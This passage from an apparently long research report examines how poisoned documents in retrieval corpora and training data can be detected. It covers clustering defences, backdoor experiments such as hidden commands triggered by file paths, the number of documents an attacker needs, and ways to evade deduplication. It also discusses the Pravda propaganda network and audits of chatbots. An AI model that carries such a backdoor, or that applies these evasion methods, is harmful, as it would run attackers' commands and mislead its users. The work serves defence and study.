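At question time, SeCon-RAG also has the language model check each retrieved document against the question, the other results and its own knowledge. This check appears to matter more than the filters on the corpus. With both in place, attacks on Mistral-12B succeeded 8% of the time on HotpotQA at the highest level of poisoning. That rate rose to 25% when Si and colleagues removed the filters, and to 56% when they removed the check.

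In the full comparison, SeCon-RAG was usually a little more accurate than TrustRAG. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA at the same level of poisoning, SeCon-RAG answered 83.6% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% and 2.7% for TrustRAG. But SeCon-RAG was slower, taking 1.06 minutes per batch on Natural Questions compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG.

### Clustering only the search results

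Planted documents are much easier to pick out among the results for the question they target than in the whole corpus. In Natural Questions, 500 planted documents make up about 0.02% of the corpus, but if five of them appear among the ten results for a question, they are half of what was retrieved.

GuardRAG uses this. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and removes any whose cosine similarity with a higher-ranked result is 0.98 or more. It then finds each remaining document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. It uses the midpoint of that gap as the clustering threshold. If the midpoint exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero instead, which in effect leaves the documents ungrouped.

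The program then starts with each document in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, until that distance exceeds the threshold. Each group of at least three gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, and compactness is roughly 1 divided by the average distance of the group's documents from that centre. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining documents to the model.

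Jiao and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the title that a football organisation gave the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five of the ten retrieved documents were planted and named the wrong title. Their nearest-neighbour distances ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, while those of the other five ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. The threshold was 0.49, so GuardRAG removed exactly the five planted documents.

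GuardRAG did worse on a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. The largest gap was between 0.57 and 0.82, so the threshold was 0.70, just under the limit. The five planted documents and four correct ones formed a single group, and GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still gave the right answer, presumably from its training.

In tests on 100 questions from each of three corpora, GuardRAG removed all black-box PoisonedRAG documents from the results for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and 95% from the results for MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. The attack success rate, averaged over six language models, was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. These rates aren't directly comparable with CleanBase's, because Jiao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's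 phrase, while Jin and colleagues had a language model judge the answer's meaning.

The base-rate problem also applies here if most questions are not under attack. On ordinary questions, GuardRAG removed an average of 1.14 of the ten results. If an attacker targets one question in 1,000, GuardRAG would remove about 1,140 harmless results for every five planted ones. But each removal affects only one answer, because the document stays in the corpus. In this test, accuracy on ordinary questions was still 90%.

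Harmless documents that agree with each other cause more trouble. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to the results, GuardRAG removed 3.56 documents per question and accuracy fell to 72%. Near-identical copies did not lower accuracy, because the program reduced them to one before clustering. A well-known fact that many sites describe in their own words can therefore look more suspicious than one they copy from a single source.

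GuardRAG also needs a group of at least three, and it removes only one group per question. When the planted documents formed two less similar groups of three and two, it still removed 99% of them and kept attack success at 6%. Against an attacker who could use the defence's output to choose documents, it removed 72%, and attack success was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. This is better than CleanBase's result in its white-box test, but the two tests used different attacks, corpora and measures.

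### How the type of corpus changes the result

CleanBase's false positive rate ranged from about 0.1% on SciFact to 4.0% on HotpotQA. The share of white-box PoisonedRAG documents it missed varied more, from 0.2% on ArguAna to 72.6% on Natural Questions. The three Wikipedia corpora are by far the largest, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from subject matter and how much from size. Templated articles, such as those Škorić and Palma found in several Wikipedias, could explain some of the false positives. A larger corpus also has more harmless pages that could fill a planted document's ten nearest-neighbour places.

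Planted documents were harder to separate from harmless ones in the search results for MS MARCO than in those for the two Wikipedia corpora. Under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, planted documents were closer on average to the harmless results than the harmless results were to one another. A fixed distance threshold of 0.4 removed 54% of planted documents on HotpotQA and 48% on Natural Questions, but only 18% on MS MARCO. GuardRAG's adaptive threshold narrowed this difference, but it also removed 10% of harmless results on MS MARCO, compared with 3% on HotpotQA.

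*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested detectors on Wikipedia articles from FEVER and on posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. One detector clustered documents by how often the retriever returned them together. Its best F1 score was 0.182 on FEVER and 0.003 on the security posts. A detector that looked for rare words scored 0.400 on FEVER and 0.010 on the security posts. Thornton's explanation is that words associated with an attack stand out in an encyclopedia but are normal in discussions of security.

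This is weak evidence about similarity graphs because the clustering used retrieval patterns instead of text similarity, the attacks used pairs of documents, and the initial comparison had only nine attacks per corpus. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory. Another of his detectors compared how often the retriever returned a document for sensitive and ordinary questions. It had the best score on both corpora, 0.632 on FEVER and 0.171 on the security posts, but it used information that a graph of the texts does not contain.

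## Can similarity graphs find poisoned documents in a model's training data?

There is little direct evidence that similarity graphs can find poisoned documents in training data. No published experiment appears to have planted documents in a pretraining corpus (the general text a model learns from first), clustered a similarity graph of that corpus and counted how many of the planted documents were found. Researchers have tested clustering on fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples used later to adapt a model to a task. Some of those results are good, but poison made up 1% to 10% of the data, thousands of times the share that can be enough to poison a model during pretraining.

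CleanBase, the detector by Jin and colleagues, relies on poisoned documents sharing a target question, and documents planted for training need not share one. A training corpus is also far larger than the corpora in CleanBase's tests and contains more harmless repetition. The web data for Olmo 3 had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, about 1,800 times as many as the largest corpus tested. At its false positive rate on Natural Questions, CleanBase would flag about 175 million harmless documents. If a poisoned document is missed and found only after training, the model may also have to be trained again.

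### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead of their share.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained three models with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict, and counted the attack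 as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

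The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. In its post about the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A follow-up a year later suggests that some behaviours need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent that types commands on a user's computer download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was either a rare string of punctuation or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur in an ordinary request. The table shows some of their results after the complete training process. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

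| Poisoned documents | Model parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
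| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 92.7% |

The figure of 500,000 follows from the poison rate of 0.1%. All five runs with 250 documents failed. The rows with fewer than 500,000 documents are single runs, and the three runs behind the 10.5% figure ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the order of the middle rows may be due to chance. We can't tell from these results whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour.

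A fine-tuning experiment does support the number. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to train an agent to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

Post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, can also remove backdoors planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive it. The file-path backdoor did, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

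If an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, a filter can help without finding all of them. For example, if 250 must reach the final corpus, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, which is true if the attacker can plant more documents with almost no extra effort.

### Getting the documents into the corpus

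In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued that an outsider could cheaply poison training data by buying expired web domains that a dataset still lists or by editing Wikipedia. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite their estimate that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

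Neither route covers most of the web, and the 2023 work did not follow the text through the filters that developers apply. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did both for public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted text. Of these comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the remainder survived the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training data is therefore

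0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. A bot could do that, but some sites that show comments may block bots, which would raise the number.

### A group of 250 among ordinary groups

A group of 250 similar documents is unremarkable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains a software licence on 400,000 pages, a shop's product template on 30,000 and a news agency story on 250. If the attacker's 250 documents are copies of one text, they form a group that looks like the news story's. Ranking groups by size puts the licence and the template at the top, and, as in C4, there are too many small groups to inspect.

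Some tools for retrieval corpora treat large groups of duplicates as less suspicious. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) gives them less weight because they often come from templates. This makes sense for repeated licence text, but it doesn't help to separate 250 planted pages from 250 copies of a news story.

The poisoned documents may also not form a group. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get a single page into the training data could make that page longer. If one very long page can replace 250 short ones, which the experiments did not test, the poison would be one node in the graph, with no planted neighbours.

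### Three kinds of resemblance

Whether edges join the planted documents depends on what the attacker repeats across them. The next table compares pairs of documents by the Jaccard similarity of their three-word shingles. The lengths are illustrative, and the calculation ignores chance overlaps.

| What the attacker repeats | Example | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A whole page | A 500-word notice with one word changed | 0.99 |
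| A passage inside different pages | A 37-word comment on two 500-word pages | 0.03 |
| A message in varied wording | A five-word command in two 150-word documents | 0.01 |
| A trigger in unrelated text | A three-word trigger in two 1,500-word documents | 0.0003 |

**Copied text.** MinHash will find nearly all the whole-page copies, so ordinary deduplication may stop the attack without anyone noticing it. If every copy is identical, a global search leaves one. If the copies differ slightly, searching the corpus in 32 separate parts, as was done for Olmo 3, leaves at most 32. Deduplicating each of 96 web snapshots separately could leave 96. All three numbers are below 100 poisoned documents, which were too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiments.

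Weighting could undo part of this protection, because the Olmo 3 policy could turn those 32 copies into 224. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated copies of a few poisoned documents work as well as an equal number of distinct ones.

An attacker can avoid MinHash by having a language model write each document separately, so that the documents share a message but not their wording. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) measured the similarity of 588 documents planted for retrieval. All of them argued for chosen sides of disputed questions, but no two had an embedding cosine above 0.95. In a comparison set of 1,478 human-written texts, six had a cosine above 0.95 with another text. That threshold is strict, and the result doesn't show what a lower one would find.

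Embeddings should do better when the message is the main subject of every document, as with the helmet pages. Hu and colleagues deliberately avoided making it the main subject. They had a language model write documents across 20 technical domains, with 500 topics in each, and in 50 styles, such as a forum answer, a manual page or a note about a software change. Every document included the same rule, that a certain trigger should lead to a certain command, as though it were a routine detail.

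Suppose an attacker draws 250 documents at random from those 10,000 topics. Only about three of the 31,125 possible pairs would share a topic. An embedding that mainly reflects topic would therefore link hardly any planted documents to one another, and would place each one among legitimate pages about databases or networks. I calculated this from the design used by Hu and colleagues, who did not run a clustering test.

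The poisoned documents behind the gibberish backdoor may share no wording except the trigger. In the language-switching backdoor, the trigger was three Latin words, and the text after it was in German. Two such documents share only one three-word shingle, so no practical similarity threshold would link them. An embedding model might place the gibberish documents close together because they are all gibberish, but that is a guess.

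A quality filter could catch strange text with less compute than a similarity graph. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model a secret response without showing it the secret prompt, so the poisoned documents don't share a trigger. NVIDIA's quality classifier rated all of these documents as low quality. But the attack wasn't designed to be stealthy, and the documents in which Hu and colleagues hid their rule read like normal technical writing.

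A graph could also join documents that contain the same rare string, even if the rest of their text differs. This would connect the documents with the hidden command, which all include the same web address, and those with a rare trigger. Choosing which strings to examine is difficult, because a large corpus contains many surnames, part numbers and package names that occur in a few hundred documents, and legitimate installation guides also include instructions to download and run a script. Such a graph would be most useful after someone has discovered a trigger or a suspicious address, because a single search would then find the other documents that contain it.

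### Tests on the text itself

In the closest thing to a direct test on pretraining data, Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their pipeline and found that it did not affect the survival of planted comments. Such a filter would rarely affect it, because two unrelated pages with the same comment have a similarity of about 0.03 (see the table), far below any usual threshold. The pages also came from a small sample of one crawl, which would contain few copies of any given page.

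A search for repeated passages might find more. The planted question-and-answer pairs averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 225 characters, which is below Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum for repeated passages but close to the 50-token minimum that some other pipelines use. A program that separates comments from the main page could also make each comment its own node. Identical comments would then form an obvious group, and an embedding model might connect reworded ones.

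Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, such as one car brand being better than another. Rewriting would also give exact copies different wording, so a search for copies should come first.

Researchers could run better tests without training a new model. They could plant 250 documents of each kind in a real corpus, run several deduplication and clustering methods, and count how many planted documents remain. Comparing these counts with the numbers that earlier attacks needed would give a first estimate of how much protection the methods provide.

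Fine-tuning data has had a proper test, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. Each example consists of an input and a response, and the attacker adds a trigger to some inputs and a malicious sentence to their responses. The method clusters the responses in four steps:

1. A small, trusted model produces its own response to each input.
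2. The program splits the response in the dataset into sentences and marks the example as suspicious if any sentence shares too few word pairs with the trusted model's response.
3. It converts the suspicious responses into TF-IDF vectors, which give more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others, and clusters them with k-means.
4. It keeps the cluster whose members are most spread out and deletes the rest, on the assumption that poisoned responses resemble one another more than clean ones do.

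The method was tested on two sets of Chinese–English translations in which 1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. It found 96% to nearly 100% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero. The attack's success rate fell from 80–92% to zero.

The attack suited clustering because the poisoned responses contained the same malicious sentence. An attacker who varied the sentence would leave looser clusters. The fourth step can also delete clean examples, though the results don't show this. If k-means divides the suspicious examples into two or more clusters, the program deletes all but one cluster, even when the dataset contains no poison.

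Chen and colleagues added the trusted model because clustering a whole dataset used too much memory and gave unstable results. They also note that clean and poisoned examples can be harder to tell apart when only a small share of the data is poisoned. Both problems would be much worse in a pretraining corpus, which also has no separate responses to compare.

### Clustering what the model computes

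Documents that share only a trigger may look unrelated as text but produce similar activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, compare activations to find poisoned images in a classifier's training data.

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs. A network that learns this recognises real speed limit signs by their digits and the planted images by the sticker, so their activations differ even though they get the same label. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies the two methods in its title to medical images and describes the steps.

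Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, reduces their activations to ten dimensions and divides them into two groups with k-means. It treats the smaller group as suspicious. Because k-means returns two groups even for a label without poisoned images, the 2026 version flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the images.

Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the activations of one label vary most. If a_i is the activation of image i and ā is the average, the image's score is

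s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)²

Suppose 90 clean images lie at 0 along this direction and 10 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and each poisoned image scores 81.

This works only if the poison is common enough to determine the direction v. In the example, if a share p of the images is poisoned, the variance from the poison is 100p(1 − p), which is 9 when p is 10%. If clean images have a variance of 1 in some other direction, the poison's variance is larger only when p is above about 1%. If 250 of 9.7 billion documents were poisoned, the variance from the poison would be about 0.000003, and v would instead reflect some ordinary difference between documents.

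Unlike clustering the documents themselves, these methods can group documents that share no wording or subject, because they measure how a model processes each one. But they need a model that has already learned the backdoor, so someone must train it on the suspect data, remove the documents the method flags and retrain it. They also need labels to divide the data, which ordinary web text lacks.

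### Results on language models

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that defences built for classification don't carry over to text generation. Newer methods apply clustering to fine-tuning data. CUBE trains a small model on the data and clusters its internal representations by density. GraCeFul calculates each example's gradient for the model's output layer, which describes how the example would change that layer's weights during training. It then compresses the gradients, clusters them and flags the smaller group. It can do this before fine-tuning begins.

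*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared both with its own method on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the data poisoned. That method also uses gradients but scores each example separately. The paper found that a poisoned example spreads its changes over more directions than a clean one, probably because it trains the model on both the normal task and the backdoor. The table shows the range over four attacks on WebQA, a set of questions and answers. Precision is calculated from the published scores.

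| Method | Poisoned examples found | Precision | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 33–36% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | 89–90% | About 100% | 0% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54–58% | 0% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99% of the time. CUBE caught all the poisoned examples but, judging by its precision, also discarded 20% or more of the clean ones. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples, but too few remained to install the backdoor.

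GraCeFul was much less reliable on the translation data that Chen and colleagues used. On samples of 10,000 examples, it found between 34% and 100% of the poisoned examples, depending on the trigger and the dataset. In one case it found 49%, and the attack's success rate fell only from 82% to 79%. The systematic review also describes mixed results for CUBE, which works best when the trigger is a writing style.

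Zhao and colleagues argue that clustering needs enough poisoned examples to form a group and can fail when they are very rare or in the majority. They claim that GradSentry works when 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned. Even 1% is more than 6,000 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

Speed may be a smaller obstacle than false positives. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so scoring 9.7 billion documents would take 6 to 15 years on one machine, or two to six days on a thousand. Web pages are longer than these examples and would take more time. GradSentry's precision on WebQA implies a false positive rate of 8% to 10%. At that rate, it would remove more than 700 million harmless documents to find a few hundred poisoned ones.

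## How can coordinated publishing be told from ordinary copying?

As the helmet pages showed, a similarity graph can help an analyst find a group of matching documents but cannot show whether they belong to a campaign. To decide that, the analyst needs evidence about who published them, when, and whether the publishers pretended to be independent.

### Dense groups without a campaign

News is the most familiar example of ordinary copying. Silcock and colleagues note that wire services and syndicates once supplied more than half the content of American local newspapers. Editors at several stages could change or cut a story, and local papers wrote their own headlines, so honest copies can look deliberately varied. Press releases and software licences also form large groups of near-duplicates because their authors want people to copy them.

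Templated articles can make up much of a respectable source. When Škorić and Palma removed articles that closely resembled others, the Serbian Wikipedia corpus shrank by 58%, from 528,932 articles to 224,439, while the Bulgarian one shrank by only 5%. They attribute such differences to editorial practices and community size. Because repetition varies this much between neighbouring languages, an unusual amount of it is poor evidence of a coordinated campaign.

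Web archives also create duplicates by fetching the same page repeatedly. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb2. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. In such a corpus, 40 identical documents may be 40 captures of one page, so an analyst should count websites before documents.

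### Two groups of forty articles

Suppose a search finds two groups of 40 articles, each on a different website. In the first group, newspapers carry a wire service's report on the bicycle helmet. In the second, one company has posted a false report on 40 sites that pose as separate local outlets. All 780 pairs of articles in each group have similarity scores above 0.90, so both groups are cliques and their graphs look the same. The table adds hypothetical evidence from outside the articles' text.

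| Evidence | Wire story | Network of sites | Who else does what the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication times | Spread over two days | All within ten minutes | Newspapers that post agency copy automatically |
| Credit | 31 sites name the agency | No site names a source | Editors who cut the credit line |
| Authors | The agency's reporter, or nobody | 40 different names | Papers that put a local name on agency copy |
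| Hosting | 22 providers | One server | Newspaper chains |
| Links | Mostly to each paper's own pages | Mostly to one another | Newspaper chains |
| Stated owners | 27 companies, correctly named | 40 different owners, all invented | Hardly anyone |

Most of these signals have an innocent explanation, and some are hard to detect in a corpus. Publication times may be missing, for example, because a training corpus may record only when a crawler fetched a page, which can be weeks after publication. Shared hosting is weak evidence when the provider is large. If one company hosts a fifth of all news sites, about eight of any 40 unrelated news sites will be its customers. Chance is a much less likely explanation when all 40 are on one small server.

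Hosting data has helped to connect real propaganda sites. Reliable Russian News (RRN) and WarOnFakes, which publishes supposed fact-checks, both spread Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023) cites a report by the research group EU Disinfo Lab that their hosting infrastructure is connected, and a separate claim that RRN reuses articles from WarOnFakes. The two findings support each other because they come from different kinds of evidence. An analyst should find groups separately for each kind of evidence before combining the results, since a graph that mixes both kinds of edges can merge unrelated groups.

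A rough calculation shows how much each signal adds. Suppose that one in 1,000 groups of this kind comes from a campaign, and that all the sites share a server in 80% of campaigns but only 4% of ordinary groups. A shared server is then 20 times as likely in a campaign as in an ordinary group, and finding one raises the probability of a campaign from 0.1% to about 2%. If different names on the same text are 25 times as likely in a campaign, also finding them raises the probability to 33%. If false statements about ownership are 400 times as likely, finding those too raises it to 99.5%.

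The 33% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the server and the names as independent evidence. A newspaper chain may run all its sites on one server and also put local names on shared articles. The chain differs from the network because it discloses who owns its papers. The false claim of independence deserves the most weight, since it also makes the content coordinated in the sense used here.

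### Comparing whole sites

An analyst can learn much more about the relationship between two sites from a year of articles than from a single one. The analyst can build a second graph in which each node is a website and each edge is weighted by the share of articles that the two sites have in common.

Suppose each newspaper publishes 100 articles a day and takes half of them from a pool of 500 agency stories. Two papers that choose independently will share about five of 195 distinct articles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. Each fake site also publishes 100 articles a day but takes 90 from a pool of 100, so two of these sites will share about 81 of 119 distinct articles, a similarity of 0.68. This measure makes it easy to distinguish the two groups, which were identical in the document graph, although a newspaper chain with shared national pages could also score 0.68.

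Researchers who study social media build similar networks of accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) draws an edge between two accounts if traces of their behaviour are unusually similar, such as the images they post, the order of their hashtags, the posts they share or the times at which they act. Removing weak edges leaves groups of accounts that may be working together. The paper applies this method to five case studies of Twitter campaigns, on subjects that include the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation.

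These networks are hard to validate because there is rarely a complete list of the accounts that worked together. Reading through the detected groups gives some idea of how many are false, but not of how many campaigns the method missed. Members of a fan club or a protest movement can also share the same posts within minutes without deceiving anybody. Giving rare traces more weight helps, since two accounts that share an obscure post have more in common than two that share the day's most popular one.

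### Searching outward from known sources

Coordinated publishing is easier to tell from ordinary copying when the source of some documents is already known. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with any of these articles.

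The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the 189 million in that part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Human annotators generally suspected that one document in a matched pair was copied from the other, or that both were copied from a common source. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, so a list of such domains would have missed most of them.

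A match of this kind is evidence of where the wording came from, but it does not show that the person who posted it is part of a campaign, because anyone can paste an official article into a forum. Waight and colleagues have good reason to include these copies, since a model can learn from the text whoever posted it. To identify the members of a campaign, an analyst would still have to examine the sites.

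Li and colleagues instead compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and extracted every page from those addresses in the two corpora, without comparing any texts. State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb2. This method finds articles that have no copies but misses copies on other sites. It also covers outlets such as the BBC, which is publicly funded, editorially independent and open about who runs it.

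### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that began in April 2022. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network has about 150 sites in dozens of languages. About 40 are in Russian and have names that refer to places in Ukraine, such as News-Kiev.ru. Others, such as NATO.News-Pravda.com, target particular countries or subjects.

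The evidence from outside the text is strong in this case. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the network. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites publish about 20,000 articles every 48 hours. Yet one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT.com, the Russian state broadcaster's site.

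The large number of articles and the lack of readers led the American Sunlight Project to suspect that the real audience was software. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, and they describe the intent as potential. The same evidence would also fit a contractor paid by volume.

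A document-similarity graph would not cleanly separate the Pravda network's pages from other pages. The network's sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a Pravda page may fall in the same group as the original article and any legitimate page that quotes it at length. The network also translates articles, and MinHash would not connect a French version with a Finnish one because they share almost no word sequences. A multilingual embedding model might connect them, but it might also connect independent reports of the same event.

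### Two audits of chatbot answers

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots that used 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. It worded each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland for their paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They used five of NewsGuard's prompts, plus three on widely debunked claims and five on details found in Pravda stories.

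| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |
| Answers that used Pravda links to support a false claim | Not reported | 1% |

The two audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda than on how often they repeated its claims. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap in repetition rates. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. In addition, a third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to obtain misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

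NewsGuard's 34% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. It also poorly estimates the network's influence, because the same claims circulate elsewhere. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda story containing one, and some of those debunked it. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may have influenced other answers without a visible link.

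The 5% figure is also uncertain. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each of which the researchers entered 32 times across the chatbots and locations, so different prompts could change the result considerably. Results also varied between chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Models released since then may behave differently.

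### Manipulation or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Fourteen of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts on specific Pravda stories. The prompts on widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network on all kinds of questions.

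That prediction is doubtful for chatbots that search the web. On a widely reported subject, a search engine has many reputable pages to return, so even a very large number of planted pages may not reach the top results. The same pages can dominate the results when few others have written about the subject. We would therefore expect links to appear only on obscure questions whether the network fills gaps deliberately or by accident. The audit is better evidence of how far the network's influence extends than of what the network intended.

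The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids. They think this is unlikely here because Pravda sites republish material from pro-Kremlin sources whether or not Western media have covered it. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that some chatbot errors come from claims that spread into data voids and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

Copied pages can make a claim look better supported than it is, whatever the intention behind them. NewsGuard asked chatbots why the Ukrainian president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, although he had not banned it. One chatbot repeated the claim and cited three articles, all from the same Pravda site. A program that grouped search results by wording and operator could count those articles as one source. Grouping them would not correct the answer if no reliable page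 existed, but it would give the chatbot a reason to express doubt.

In a controlled experiment, Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about territorial disputes, and the models' answers moved towards the claims of the country that had published the articles. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreign readers. The experiment measured the effect of such articles once a retriever has selected them, but not how often it selects them.

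### Has any model learned from the network?

Both audits mainly measured retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, so it had almost certainly found the article by searching. English-language Pravda pages had also barely entered Common Crawl, the usual source of training data, by then. Common Crawl had archived only 37 of these pages by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

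It is far from certain that the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl will skew future models' answers on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. DFRLab concludes that they almost certainly will, though it calls their number paltry beside the billions of pages in Common Crawl. Even if all 40,000 came from one crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, and developers' filters would remove some of them. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments are a poor guide, because the training data had little other text about the trigger, while a great deal has been written about Russia and Ukraine.

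DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model released without chatbot training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The investigators used older material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared. They therefore could not test whether the model had learned from Pravda.

The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce any RRN articles, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 RRN pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived pages do not always reach a model's training data. The RRN articles may instead have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to memorize them, since models rarely reproduce text that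 appears there only once.

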